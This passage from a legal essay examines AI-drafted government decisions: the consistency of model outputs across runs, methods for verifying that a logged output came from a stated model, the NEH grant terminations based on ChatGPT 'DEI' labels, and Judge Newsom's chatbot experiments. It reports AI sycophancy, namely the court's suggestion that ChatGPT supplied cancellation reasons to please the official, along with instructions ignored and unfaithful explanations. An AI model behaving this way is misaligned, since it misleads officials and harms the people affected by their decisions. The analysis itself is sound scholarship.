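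The National Law Review's *Same Question, Different Answers* (2025) summarizes its author's tests of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, with 1,000 runs of each task. Answers counted as consistent only if both the reasoning and the outcome matched, so the results look worse than Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's and are not directly comparable. The models were 97 to 100 percent consistent on multiple-choice questions about legal knowledge. When they applied the law to new facts, consistency fell to 17 to 61 percent, depending on the model, and every model scored below 26 percent at finding and citing authorities. Consistency in applying the law rose to 62 to 92 percent when there were fewer and shorter subtasks. Using a button to have a model read 212 pages and draft a decision in one step resembles the harder tasks.

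### Newer models and substitutes

Nobody seems to have published results for the same 500 questions on 2026 models. An exact repeat will soon be harder, because OpenAI is due to remove the GPT-4o snapshot used in the study from its API in January 2027. The closest recent evidence comes from studies in which models grade other models' work, also by choosing among a few options.

Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran four models ten times each on the same comparisons at temperature zero, without changing the model versions. On one set of comparisons, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13 percent of its verdicts, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 4.9 percent, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed between 5 and 10 percent. Most of the changes were on close calls. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found the same pattern in Jev, a model that attaches a probability to its verdicts. Across five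 passes over one set of test items, every verdict that changed had an average probability between 0.4 and 0.6.

Ayyagari had planned to compare Gemini 2.5 Pro with an older snapshot, but the platform retired the snapshot during the study.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) has more reassuring results for a newer model. Claude Opus 4.8 classified 774 pieces of work by AI agents eight times each, and all eight verdicts agreed for 91.1 percent of them. Most disagreements were between two neighboring categories. If the same holds for benefit decisions, most re-runs would reproduce the original result. The exceptions would tend to be close cases, which people have the most reason to appeal.

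A model that answers consistently in one afternoon may answer differently days later. In early runs for *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), one case got the same verdicts in nine of ten runs at temperature zero, and the opposite answer in all three runs six days later. One case is weak evidence, but an expert could easily guard against the problem by spreading the runs over several days.

A model can also give the same wrong answer every time. In *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) tested models on eligibility rules with nested exceptions, where A is required unless B applies, unless C overrides B. In March 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 failed seven of 68 scenarios under an invented law on certifying spacecraft, each time rejecting someone who qualified. The researchers ran those seven scenarios ten times each and got no correct answers. A re-run in March would therefore have reproduced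 the mistaken denials. By April most of the failures had disappeared under the same model alias, so a re-run then would have wrongly suggested that the March denials were flukes. The researchers work for a company that sells a rule-based alternative, so they have an interest in the result, but they have released their scenarios and test scripts.

Running the prompt on a substitute model adds the differences between models to this variation. On Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's questions, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked the same winner 79 percent of the time, and each agreed with Gemini 1.5 Pro 70 to 72 percent of the time. Random picks would agree half the time. A substitute from another vendor might therefore pick a different winner than the original on a fifth or more of hard questions, partly because each model's own answers vary between runs.

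A newer model from the same vendor does not necessarily provide better evidence of what a retired model wrote. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites research on eight generations of ChatGPT models in which the rate of false legal citations did not fall steadily. GPT-5.1 produced them more often than the best GPT-4o release of mid-2024. If a retired model gave an official a false citation, an answer from its successor without that citation would not show that the official invented it.

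### What twenty runs can establish

Suppose that 17 of 20 re-runs of Pruitt's request favor denial. The observed share is 85 percent, but 20 runs are a small sample of what the model might write. The Wilson interval is a standard way to express that uncertainty:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share, n is the number of runs, and z is 1.96 for a 95 percent interval. For 17 out of 20, the interval runs from about 64 to 95 percent.

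| Re-runs that favor denial | Observed share | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 20 of 20 | 100% | 84% to 100% |
| 17 of 20 | 85% | 64% to 95% |
| 10 of 20 | 50% | 30% to 70% |
| 170 of 200 | 85% | 79% to 89% |

In Pruitt's case, 17 of the 20 runs produced a denial, so denial was the model's usual answer to this request. But a draft in her favor was a real possibility, with a chance of somewhere between 5 and 36 percent. The agency could use the result to show that the March draft was not unusual, though even 20 denials out of 20 would be consistent with a favorable draft up to about one time in six.

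As the spacecraft scenarios show, the 85 percent is not the probability that the denial was correct. It also doesn't describe the caseworker's behavior, since the caseworker saw one draft and might have rejected another. The interval accounts only for the uncertainty from the small number of runs. It assumes that each run is independent and that the service behaves as it did in March, and it can't correct for a switched alias, a different temperature or a page missing from the saved request.

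The expert should also decide what counts as a denial before reading the drafts. A letter that continues payment for six months and then orders another review could be classified either way, and reclassifying two letters would change a result of 17 out of 20 to 15.

### Checking that a logged answer came from the stated model

Before relying on a saved draft, a court may want to know whether the model named in the log wrote it. A contractor could have altered the text, or the company running the model could have used a cheaper, compressed version. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes two recent failures. Some companies' versions of the open-weight model Kimi K2 were only 61 to 72 percent similar to a reference version on one measure. At Anthropic, a bug that blocked the most likely tokens went unnoticed for weeks, and some answers to English prompts contained Thai or Chinese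 characters. A log from those weeks could have the right snapshot name but contain faulty output that a re-run after the repair would not reproduce.

Comparing the logged text with one new run is a poor test, because genuine outputs differ. Karvonen and colleagues use the seed, the starting number from which software generates the apparently random part of its choices. With the same seed, the random part repeats exactly. The verifier feeds the logged prompt and answer through a trusted copy of the model, adds the same random amounts to the token scores, and calculates for each position

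d = (highest total among all tokens) − (total for the logged token)

If the logged token is the one the trusted copy would have chosen, the gap d is zero. Rounding occasionally causes small gaps, while a different model or setting causes more and larger ones. The verifier averages d over many tokens and compares the result with a threshold taken from runs known to be genuine.

In tests on three fairly small open-weight models, over 98 percent of tokens matched when the provider was honest. When a model had been compressed to 4-bit numbers, the method could detect the change almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Subtler changes typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. A two-page letter might have about 1,000 tokens, enough to detect a crude substitution but perhaps not a small change in settings. The verifier also needs the unedited draft, because the caseworker's edits would look like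 errors by the model.

The vendor of a hosted model holds the weights, the exact settings and the seed, which are most of what the method needs. A vendor that keeps its weights secret would have to run the check itself or let an independent expert run it under supervision. Without the seed, a verifier can measure how probable the logged text is under the model, but detecting faults such as compression then takes roughly five to ten times as much text.

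*TOPLOC* (2025) uses fingerprints, which are compact records of the model's internal calculations. The vendor saves a fingerprint while the model writes, and a third party can later run the same text through the model and check the new calculations against it. Fingerprints take less than a thousandth of the storage the full calculations would need. But Karvonen and colleagues point out that a dishonest vendor could write any text, run it through the model afterwards and save a perfect fingerprint. A fingerprint shows only that the text and the calculations match, so the court would still need a log that nobody could alter later.

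Cryptographic proofs could show that a vendor ran a particular model without revealing its weights, but they are very slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that takes 2,646 seconds per token for a model of seven billion weights, which is small by current standards. At that rate, a 1,000-token letter would take about a month. *TensorCommitments* (2026) and *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) propose methods that need less computation because they check only parts of the calculation. *Seal, Then Sample* also lists what someone must register beforehand besides the weights, including the version of the software that splits text into tokens, the rule for choosing tokens and the version of the system that runs the model. An agency can ask its vendor to record these details, but it cannot discover them itself after an appeal begins.

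### Why a re-run says little about the official's reasons

Even a verified result is evidence about the model, but Pruitt is appealing the caseworker's decision. Under *Chenery*, the agency can't use the 17 matching drafts to replace the reason it gave in March with a better one. The other three drafts don't help Pruitt much either, since a deferential court would not overturn a denial merely because another caseworker might have granted the claim.

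The claimant might argue that the agency settled her claim by something like a coin toss. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme mention James Shull, a Virginia judge who tossed a coin in a child custody case and was removed from office by the state's highest court. The comparison is fair if the caseworker signed whatever the program produced. If the caseworker read the medical file and agreed with the draft, chance determined which draft she saw, but she still made the decision. Evidence that the program's output varies between runs would then help the claimant mainly by giving the court a reason to ask whether the caseworker did read the file.

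The agency can reply that people vary too. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) reports that on a set of legal questions, a typical person's answer was 21 to 23 percentage points from the average human answer. GPT-4.1's answers were 19.7 points away and Claude Opus 4.1's were 22.9. By this measure, these models look about as typical as one ordinary person, but the law assigns the decision to a particular official, who is expected to have reasons for it.

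A re-run may also produce an explanation, especially from a reasoning model that writes out its steps. An explanation is faithful if it describes what actually led to the answer, and evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that nobody should assume it does. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's models produced sound arguments for opposite winners from identical text. The written analysis may well have led to the answer, since it came first, but a tiny early difference probably decided which side the analysis favored. Pruitt would not learn that from either letter. *Wrong and More Confident* reports that DeepSeek's R1, given the same prompt twice, reached the same correct answer by derivations that differed token by token, so the steps in a new run need not match the steps behind an old answer. Simpson and colleagues describe fluent, legal-sounding justifications that do not follow the logic of the rule.

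This evidence is indirect, because none of these studies measured how often a model's explanation leaves out what influenced its answer. Many explanations may be accurate, but a judge can't tell which ones are by reading them.

### Changing one fact

Comparing drafts with and without one fact, as Pruitt's expert could do with the rheumatologist's letter, does not require trusting the model's explanation. *Judge AI* (2025) used this design with GPT-4o, repeating an experiment that researchers had earlier run on 31 US federal judges. The experiment used an imaginary appeal in a war crimes case and varied whether the lower court's decision followed precedent and how sympathetically the file portrayed the defendant, which the law would consider irrelevant. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's answers and sympathy did not, while the human judges had shown the opposite pattern.

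Other models have performed worse when given even less relevant material. Carissa Chen, a graduate student whose work grew out of Judge Kevin Newsom's writing on chatbots, asked 16 commercial models 100 questions about the meaning of legal words, using more than 800,000 queries. According to Harvard Law School, she found that a remark such as "Red is the best color in the world" influenced the answer to whether a tomato is a vegetable. An explanation of that answer that cited only the tomato's seeds and its use in salads would omit the remark's influence.

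Suppose Pruitt's medical file includes a nurse's note that she once filed a complaint against the agency. With the note in the request, 17 of 20 drafts deny her claim, compared with 6 of 20 without it. The Wilson intervals are 64 to 95 percent with the note and 15 to 52 percent without it. They do not overlap, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference. If 14 drafts had denied the claim without the note, the second interval would be 48 to 85 percent, and chance could easily account for the difference.

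The test also needs a control, because a model may respond differently to any change in the text, even one that alters no facts. Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting from the bench*, found that slight changes in the format of a question about legal meaning could lead to wildly different conclusions. In *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), a model changed no decisions across 96 repeated requests, but it changed four of 48 when the researchers reworded the grading instructions. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) concludes that a model can become more consistent across repeated runs while becoming more sensitive to wording. *JudgeSense* (2026), which tested 25 models, recommends comparing the effect of any rewording with how much the model's answers vary on identical text.

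Besides testing the prompt without the note about the complaint, Pruitt's expert should test versions without other, harmless sentences of similar length, and alternate between all the versions over the same days. The expert should also choose the suspect fact before running the tests. Someone who tries 20 irrelevant facts at the usual 5 percent threshold can expect about one to appear significant by chance, and could present it to the court as a real effect.

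A convincing result would support an argument under *State Farm* that the agency relied on a factor Congress did not mean it to consider. Pruitt would still have to connect the draft to the decision and persuade the court to look beyond the administrative record. Access logs showing that the caseworker signed four minutes after the draft appeared, without opening the medical file, would help establish the connection.

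The same evidence may be stronger in a due process claim, because courts applying *Mathews* weigh the risk of error in the procedure generally. If the expert repeated the test on a few hundred files and denials rose when the file included a complaint, the court would have a measure of that risk, whatever Pruitt's caseworker had in mind. The agency could measure it too, and has better access to the files. But the test has to run on the original snapshot, because complaints could have affected the model that drafted the letters even if they don't affect a substitute.

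## The humanities grant terminations: ChatGPT exchanges missing from the official record

In March 2025 a federal official asked ChatGPT the same question about more than a thousand humanities grants, and within weeks the government had canceled most of them. When the grant holders sued, the government filed a record that did not mention ChatGPT. The grant holders' lawyers eventually obtained a spreadsheet of the prompt and the answers, and in May 2026 a judge ruled for the grant holders without relying on a re-run of the prompt. She had to decide why officials had canceled the grants, and she could do that from the saved prompt and answers, the emails and the officials' testimony.

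The grants came from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that funds research, books, museum exhibits and archives. In early April 2025 the government terminated more than 1,400 of them, worth over $100 million. The American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS) and two other scholarly associations sued, as did the Authors Guild and seven grant holders. Colleen McMahon, a federal judge in Manhattan, ruled for the plaintiffs in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (May 7, 2026), which describes how the terminations came about.

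### From a grant description to a termination notice

Normally, outside experts and staff assess each NEH grant application, a council of private citizens makes a recommendation, and the NEH's chair decides. In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to end support for diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), environmental justice and what he called gender ideology. NEH staff then rated recent grants "high", "medium", "low" or "not applicable" by how closely they seemed to involve those subjects.

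On March 12, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh met the NEH's leaders. They belonged to the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a unit in the president's office that was cutting federal spending. Neither had ever reviewed a humanities project or worked in government before that year. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "immigrants" and "gay", and sorted grants into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". He then used ChatGPT to look for a connection with DEI in the grants that NEH staff had rated "not applicable".

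Fox submitted each grant's short description from the NEH's spreadsheet to ChatGPT with a standard prompt. He asked whether the grant description related "at all to DEI" and told ChatGPT to respond factually in less than 120 characters, starting with "Yes" or "No" followed by a brief explanation. In a published list of the court exhibits, ACLS (2026) reports 1,162 descriptions. It also gives a last instruction, which McMahon does not quote, to avoid the phrases "this initiative" and "this description".

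Fox did not define DEI for ChatGPT, and the government admitted that he was unsure how ChatGPT interpreted the term. He also did not give ChatGPT the grant applications or expert reviews, which he and Cavanaugh had not read. ChatGPT could therefore judge each project only by its summary, and a 120-character limit left room for about twenty words of explanation.

One project, "How the City Became Plastic", was a history of how the plastics industry persuaded cities to change their building codes and waste programs. ChatGPT answered yes, explained that the industry had influenced city officials, and added the tag "#DEI", but this explanation gives no intelligible reason for the label. Another grant would have paid for a documentary on the Colfax Massacre, in which a white mob killed Black people in Louisiana in 1873. ChatGPT again answered yes, saying that the film explored an event that "significantly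 impacted Black civil rights". This answer gives a clear reason for the label, since the film is about Black history.

Fox copied the answers into a column headed "DEI Rationale" and merged them with the staff ratings. He sent the resulting lists to Michael McDonald, the NEH's acting chair. McDonald later testified that he did not know ChatGPT had written the rationales and did not think AI was an appropriate tool for this. He could see, though, that some of the rationales made little sense. On April 1 he wrote to Fox that a grant should continue if the rationale showed no DEI component, but added that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation. Their cancellation lists had about 1,477 entries, and they spared only about 40 grants from the Biden years.

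DOGE staff wrote the termination notices, typed McDonald's name at the bottom and sent them from an address outside the NEH. In one version, they told recipients that their grants no longer served the agency's needs and priorities, and that the NEH was redirecting its money to further the president's agenda. That version did not mention DEI, keywords or ChatGPT. It gave a historian no reason specific to her project that she could check, whereas Joan Pruitt could at least compare the reason in her letter with her medical file.

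### Twenty-seven documents

The government first filed an administrative record of 27 documents, all from the NEH. None showed how the grants were chosen for termination, what part DOGE had played, or that Fox had used keyword searches and ChatGPT. The plaintiffs asked for more. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case entry, *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*, the government insisted that it presumptively did not have to produce anything beyond the record, and allegedly refused to search DOGE's files at all.

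On December 18, 2025, McMahon ruled that the 27 documents were not the whole record of what the decision-makers had considered. She could not apply the *State Farm* test because the documents did not show what information anyone had examined or what criteria they had used. She ordered the government to complete the record and allowed discovery, in which each side in a lawsuit can demand documents and testimony from the other.

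McMahon's *Order* (2025), issued four days later, required the government to search the files of every executive agency and individual that had contributed to the decision, including emails and texts on any messaging app. The government had until January 16 to hand over what it found, and until January 30 to produce Fox, Cavanaugh, McDonald and Adam Wolfson, another senior NEH official, to answer questions under oath. McMahon said that the government had not made a good-faith review of the relevant files and that she would not consider any request for more time.

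The government then produced about 3,700 more documents, which for the first time included material on the keyword searches and the use of ChatGPT. McMahon later wrote that the government had misrepresented the first record to her as complete.

The breadth of the search mattered because Fox worked for DOGE and had not told McDonald about ChatGPT. The NEH had received lists of rationales, but no one could tell from a column headed "DEI Rationale" who or what had written it. An agency that searched only its own files could have produced those lists in good faith and still left the court thinking that a person had assessed each grant. The same could happen in Pruitt's case if her agency searched its own computers but not the contractor's.

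McMahon treated the AI material as part of the administrative record because officials had used it to choose which grants to cancel. She did not rule that every prompt belongs in the record. By her reasoning, Pruitt's agency would have to produce the draft letter that the caseworker edited, and probably the request that generated it. The agency might not have to produce an exchange in which the caseworker asked a chatbot to explain a medical term and then ignored the answer, although that is arguable if "considered" includes material an official read and rejected.

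### When the stated reason is not the real one

McMahon relied on *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), a Supreme Court case about Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross's decision to add a citizenship question to the census. Ross said the Justice Department wanted the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. After challengers complained that the record was incomplete, the parties agreed to add more than 12,000 pages. Those pages showed that Ross had begun exploring a citizenship question soon after taking office, and that his department had persuaded the Justice Department to request one.

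The Supreme Court found that the evidence before Ross could reasonably have supported his choice, but it still sent the decision back because the voting rights explanation was contrived. The law requires agencies to give "genuine justifications for important decisions". A court that accepted an invented justification would be reviewing a reason that had played no real part in the decision.

That fault differs from the one in *Chenery*, where lawyers supplied a new reason during the lawsuit. Ross gave his reason at the time, as the NEH did in its notices. Comparing a stated reason with the file may not expose this fault, because a false reason can fit the evidence. A court usually finds it only by seeing internal documents, which may include the prompt if the decision was made with AI. A caseworker who asks a model to "find grounds to stop this payment" has recorded a motive that the finished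 letter would not show.

In *Department of Commerce*, the trial judge ordered the government to complete the record and allowed discovery beyond it at the same time. The Supreme Court held that he should at first have required only a complete record, but it excused the mistake because the added pages justified the discovery. McMahon also ordered both at once, and another judge might have waited for the missing documents before calling witnesses. She had stronger grounds for moving quickly, however, because she had already found that the government had not searched its files in good faith. The plaintiffs were also bringing constitutional claims, and courts disagree about whether such claims allow evidence from outside the record.

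### Can an agency keep its AI exchanges private?

An agency might accept that a prompt influenced its decision and still refuse to disclose the prompt. The deliberative process privilege lets the government withhold advice, drafts and similar documents that officials produced to help reach a decision. It is meant to let staff speak frankly without fearing that their rejected ideas will become public. In *U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service v. Sierra Club* (2021), the Supreme Court applied the privilege to wildlife officials' draft opinions on a proposed regulation, even though they were the last opinions anyone wrote on that version of the proposal.

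A chatbot's draft that an official reads and discards looks much like those drafts. The prompt may have a stronger claim to protection than the answer, because it can reveal what the official was thinking. The answer comes from software, and letting a court read it will not make later answers less frank. An agency could reply that the two are hard to separate, since an answer often reveals the prompt.

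The privilege claim is weaker once officials adopt the text. In *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck & Co.* (1975), the Supreme Court held that a memorandum loses the privilege if the agency expressly adopts it as the explanation for a final decision. Fox's lists come close to that, because he recorded the answers as the reasons for canceling grants. The government could object that nobody expressly adopted the answers, since the notices never referred to them. Pruitt's caseworker signed most of the model's draft and sent it to her, so there is little left to protect except the sentences the caseworker changed.

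Even where the privilege applies, a judge can override it if the other side needs the document enough, and many judges do so when the lawsuit is about the officials' motives. A harder obstacle for someone like Pruitt is that she may never learn an exchange exists. In *Oceana v. Ross* (2019), the federal appeals court in Washington held that privileged deliberative documents are not part of the administrative record, so an agency normally need not list them. The court made an exception for cases with signs of bad faith. An agency following that rule could leave out a whole set of prompts without telling anyone.

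The humanities litigation does not settle how the privilege applies to AI. The government produced a log of documents it withheld as privileged, but McMahon reports no claim of privilege over the ChatGPT answers in her account of the record dispute. By then, the plaintiffs already had the answers.

### Why the answers counted as the government's own

The government argued that Fox had used ChatGPT only to read the grant descriptions and "bring out the context" that might connect a project with DEI. McMahon took this to mean that any discrimination in the answers came from ChatGPT. She rejected the argument and compared the government to lawyers who file briefs citing court decisions that a chatbot invented, since those lawyers cannot escape punishment by blaming the software.

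McMahon also gave more specific reasons. Fox had chosen the tool, written the prompt, set the criterion and copied the answers word for word into the lists. He described them as an "intermediary step", but neither he nor the government could name a grant that he had spared because he disagreed with ChatGPT. He defended the answers in his deposition, where lawyers questioned him under oath. Asked why a film about the Colfax Massacre was DEI, he replied that it was "focused on a singular race". McMahon held that once officials adopt an AI tool's classifications as part of an official action, the Constitution treats those classifications as the government's.

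On these facts the conclusion seems right, and it would be strange if officials could avoid the Constitution by having software sort the grants. The principle would have been harder to apply if Fox had overruled ChatGPT on a third of them. The government would still have been responsible for every classification he kept, but it could have argued that those reflected his own judgment of each project. Its best evidence would have been a log of the answers he rejected, like the one proposed in Canada's 2024 draft.

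Attribution also made it unnecessary to know how the model had reached its answers. McMahon wrote that in hundreds of responses, the rationale made clear that ChatGPT had answered yes solely because a grant concerned a particular race, sex or other protected trait. Research on model explanations gives reason to doubt that such a rationale describes what led the model to its answer. But Fox had adopted the rationale as his own reason and repeated it under oath, so it could still accurately describe his reasoning even if it was wrong about the model's.

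The prompt was arguably better evidence than ChatGPT's answers, because Fox wrote it himself. It asked whether a project related "at all to DEI", which McMahon interpreted as a filter for ideas the administration disliked. She could draw that conclusion without knowing how ChatGPT had answered.

### What the court decided and what it left open

McMahon ruled for the plaintiffs on three grounds. She held that the terminations violated the First Amendment, because officials had punished grant holders for viewpoints the officials associated with DEI and for a perceived connection with the Biden administration. The terminations also violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection, because officials had used race, religion, sex and other protected traits to choose which grants to end. Finally, they exceeded DOGE's legal powers, because Congress had put the NEH's chair in charge of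 its grants and had given DOGE no authority over them.

The third ground had little to do with AI, because DOGE would have had no power to cancel the grants even if Fox had read every application in full. The ChatGPT material was important to the first two grounds, but it was not the only evidence. The government conceded that it had canceled grants because of their perceived relation to DEI, and Fox had used a list of keywords to classify projects by race and sexual orientation before he used ChatGPT. McMahon was scathing about how he had used the tool, but none of her holdings makes it unlawful for an agency to use a chatbot to review grants.

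McMahon did not decide the claims under the Administrative Procedure Act. In 2025 the Supreme Court had issued emergency orders suggesting that such challenges to terminated grants may belong in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears contract claims against the government. McMahon saw no need to resolve that question, because the plaintiffs would gain nothing further from winning on these claims. She therefore did not rule on whether canceling a grant based on a twenty-word answer is arbitrary under *State Farm*.

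For Pruitt, who would sue under that act, the December ruling on the record is more useful than the final judgment. It supports her request for the prompt and the draft, but her agency would point out that the NEH's first record did not explain how the grants were chosen, whereas the agency can produce a letter with a specific reason and the medical file behind it. One trial judge's rulings also do not bind other courts. The Authors Guild plaintiffs have preserved their claim under the act for an appeal, and anyone citing these rulings should check whether the Second Circuit, the appeals court for New York, has since reviewed them.

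### Which ChatGPT, and in what kind of chat?

Rerunning Fox's prompt would require knowing which model he used. McMahon's account of the facts refers only to "ChatGPT" and gives no model version or account type. ACLS's exhibit list describes the surviving answers as spreadsheets and describes none of its 39 exhibits as a saved chat. The transcript of Fox's deposition, the first exhibit on the list, is the most likely place to find these details.

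If Fox used the standard model in the ChatGPT app, it was probably GPT-4o. The day after Fox testified, OpenAI announced that it would remove that model from the app. The plaintiffs' lawyers had about two weeks after questioning him before OpenAI removed it, and McMahon ruled nearly three months after the removal.

McMahon cites one column of the spreadsheet, rows 2 to 1163, for the wording of the prompt and the same column for the grant descriptions, so each row may contain everything Fox sent about one grant. That would be a better record than most agencies have of their AI use.

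However, some of the answers do not match the prompt. The one about plastics is nearly 180 characters long, although the limit was 120. It begins with "This description", and an answer about a veterans' project begins with "This initiative", the two phrases ChatGPT was supposed to avoid. The prompt also contained no instruction to add the "#DEI" tag. ChatGPT may have ignored its instructions, as models sometimes do. Fox may also have tried more than one version of the prompt. McMahon quotes rationales from several columns of the sheet, which would be consistent with Fox asking about some grants more than once or editing the answers. The original chats would show which explanation is right.

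The chats could also test McMahon's suggestion that ChatGPT may have inferred from DOGE's repeated requests that Fox wanted reasons to cancel grants, and supplied them to please him. That could have happened if he sent the descriptions one after another in a single chat, so that the model's input included the earlier questions, or if his account stored instructions or memories from previous chats. If he sent each description separately with nothing else attached, the model had no series of requests to draw on. The wording of the question could still have influenced its answers, since "at all" invites a yes. McMahon offered her suggestion only as a possibility, and her rulings do not depend on it.

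### What the spreadsheet could prove

The spreadsheet settled some questions that a re-run could not have answered, and other questions needed different evidence altogether.

| Question | Evidence in this case | Could a re-run have answered it? |
|---|---|---|
| What did Fox ask ChatGPT? | The saved prompt | No |
| What reasons did he put on the lists? | The saved answers | No, because new answers might differ |
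| Did he check the answers? | His deposition, and the absence of any example of his rejecting one | No |
| Who decided to cancel the grants? | Emails and testimony | No |
| How often would ChatGPT have given the opposite answer? | None that McMahon discussed | Yes, with the same version and the same inputs |
| What in a description led ChatGPT to say yes? | Its short rationales, which may not describe the real cause | Partly, by changing one detail at a time |

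The plaintiffs could probably have won without the spreadsheet. McDonald's email and the officials' testimony showed that DOGE had made the decisions, and the government's concession did much to prove the First Amendment claim. The equal protection claim would have been harder to prove. The plaintiffs would still have had the keyword list and some damaging testimony, but their lawyers got much of the damaging testimony from Fox by reading ChatGPT's rationales to him and asking whether he agreed.

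Officials had used Signal, a messaging app that can delete messages automatically, and some of their messages were lost. The ACLS plaintiffs asked McMahon to penalize the government for the loss. She assumed for the sake of argument that the government should have kept the messages, but she refused because the plaintiffs had already proved their case with the surviving evidence and so had not been harmed. They also had not shown that anyone deleted messages to keep them out of the lawsuit. By contrast, if the only copy of a prompt were lost, a claimant could argue that no other evidence could replace it.

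The last row of the table matters for one of McMahon's most striking comparisons. ChatGPT answered yes for a series of discussions about Chinese American veterans and no for a program in which West Texas veterans would read war literature. McMahon concluded that race explained the difference. ChatGPT's rationale supports her, since it praised the first project for recognizing the contributions of Chinese American veterans. But the two descriptions differed in other ways, and a single pair of answers cannot show which difference affected the model's answers. An expert could have tested this by deleting "Chinese American" from the first description and running both versions many times. McMahon did not need that experiment to judge Fox's reasons, but a court would need it to decide whether the model itself was biased.

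Experiments with ChatGPT also could not show that a particular grant would have survived a different answer. McMahon counted 1,057 canceled grants that the process had marked as DEI. DOGE canceled the remaining grants, roughly 400 of the 1,477 on the cancellation lists, because they dated from the Biden years. If the historian of plastics reran the prompt today and got a "No", she would have good evidence that the label was arbitrary, but she might have lost her grant even without the label.

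## Judges who consulted chatbots: published queries and missing ones

The holders of the humanities grants could demand Fox's spreadsheet because they were suing the government he worked for. Someone who suspects that a judge used a chatbot is in a weaker position, because appeals courts review the judge's published reasons and rarely ask how the judge arrived at them. In two cases in 2024, Kevin Newsom, a judge on the US Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit, chose to publish his questions to chatbots and their answers. A trial judge in Argentina did not disclose that he had used a chatbot, and an appeals court found out only because he had left a line of its reply in his judgment.

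### A trampoline and a robbery

James Snell, a landscaper in Alabama, installed an in-ground trampoline in a family's backyard. A girl later hurt her face on its wooden edge, and her father sued. Snell's insurer refused to defend him, although his policy covered injuries arising from "landscaping". In *James Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Company*, Judge Branch (2024) wrote for the court that the insurer owed him nothing because he had stated in his application that he did not build recreational equipment.

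Newsom agreed, but he had already spent hours on whether the job was landscaping, and dictionaries had not settled it. One of his law clerks asked ChatGPT, "What is the ordinary meaning of 'landscaping'?" and then, "Is installing an in-ground trampoline 'landscaping'?" ChatGPT defined the word as changing the visible features of land for aesthetic or practical purposes, and answered yes to the second question. Newsom put the same questions to Google's Bard, which called the second "a matter of opinion". He described these queries in a separate opinion and published one answer to each question from each product.

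Newsom's (2024) second experiment, in a concurrence in *United States v. Deleon*, was more careful. Joseph Deleon had pointed a gun at a cashier while demanding the money in the register. Federal sentencing guidelines lengthen a robber's sentence if he "physically restrained" someone, and earlier Eleventh Circuit rulings required the judges to count pointing the gun as restraint. Newsom argued that those rulings were wrong. He knew of no reputable dictionary that defined the whole phrase, so he asked ChatGPT and then Claude what it meant. When he repeated the question to Claude, he got a slightly different answer, which worried him.

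On August 9, 2024, Newsom asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash the same question ten times each, in a new chat every time: "What is the ordinary meaning of 'physically restrained'?" ChatGPT's answers varied in length by a sentence or two, and Claude's in the number of examples. Newsom still found a "common core" in all thirty answers, that restraint requires tangible force from either a person's body or an object. He concluded that the variation was harmless and even useful because, he reasoned, Americans asked the same question would also agree on the core meaning while differing on the details.

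The comparison is weaker than it looks because ten answers from one model all come from the same weights. They show how consistent the model is, but they can all share the same mistake. Newsom did not claim scientific certainty and treated the answers as one aid among several. Snell lost because of his application, and precedent decided Deleon's appeal, so neither outcome depended on the answers.

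### What the two appendices contain

Newsom printed the exchanges in appendices to his opinions. The appendices document the text of the queries and answers well, but include little about the model and settings that produced the answers.

| Part of the call | *Snell* | *Deleon* |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | "ChatGPT" and "Bard", with no version | Three model names, with no dated snapshot |
| System prompt | Missing | Missing |
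| User prompt | Both questions in full | The question in full |
| Retrieved material | None mentioned | None mentioned |
| Sampling settings | Missing | The apps' defaults, which Newsom could not find out |
| Output | One answer to each question from each product | Ten answers from each model |
| Date | Missing | August 9, 2024 |
| What the judge did with the output | Explained in the opinion | Explained in the opinion |

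In *Deleon*, a law clerk also put the question to OpenAI's Playground, a site for testing models, with the temperature set to zero. The answer described restraint through physical measures "rather than verbal commands or psychological tactics". Of the answers Newsom discussed, this one may bear most directly on a robber who only points a gun, since the cashier stayed put out of fear. But this run is less fully documented than the others, because Newsom did not name the model and reported only one run.

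Readers can still use the appendices to judge, without running a model, whether the thirty answers share the core that Newsom found. He also disclosed that he had at first repeated his question to Claude within the same chat, so the model's input included the earlier exchange. That may explain part of the difference that worried him, so readers can give that difference less weight.

Readers would struggle to repeat the experiment with the same models. Google had replaced Bard before *Snell* came out, and in autumn 2025 Google and Anthropic withdrew Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from general use. Anthropic should still have the weights of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but a reader of the opinion has no right to use them. OpenAI has also removed GPT-4o from the ChatGPT app. It kept some dated versions in its API for longer, but the opinion does not show which version answered Newsom.

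A critic who doubts Newsom's conclusion can therefore no longer reword the question and try it on the same models. The obvious test would be to ask whether pointing a gun at someone physically restrains him. Newsom deliberately avoided such questions in *Deleon*. By the end of *Snell*, he had decided that a model, like a dictionary, is better at describing how people use a word than at applying it to the facts of a case.

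### Newsom's case for asking

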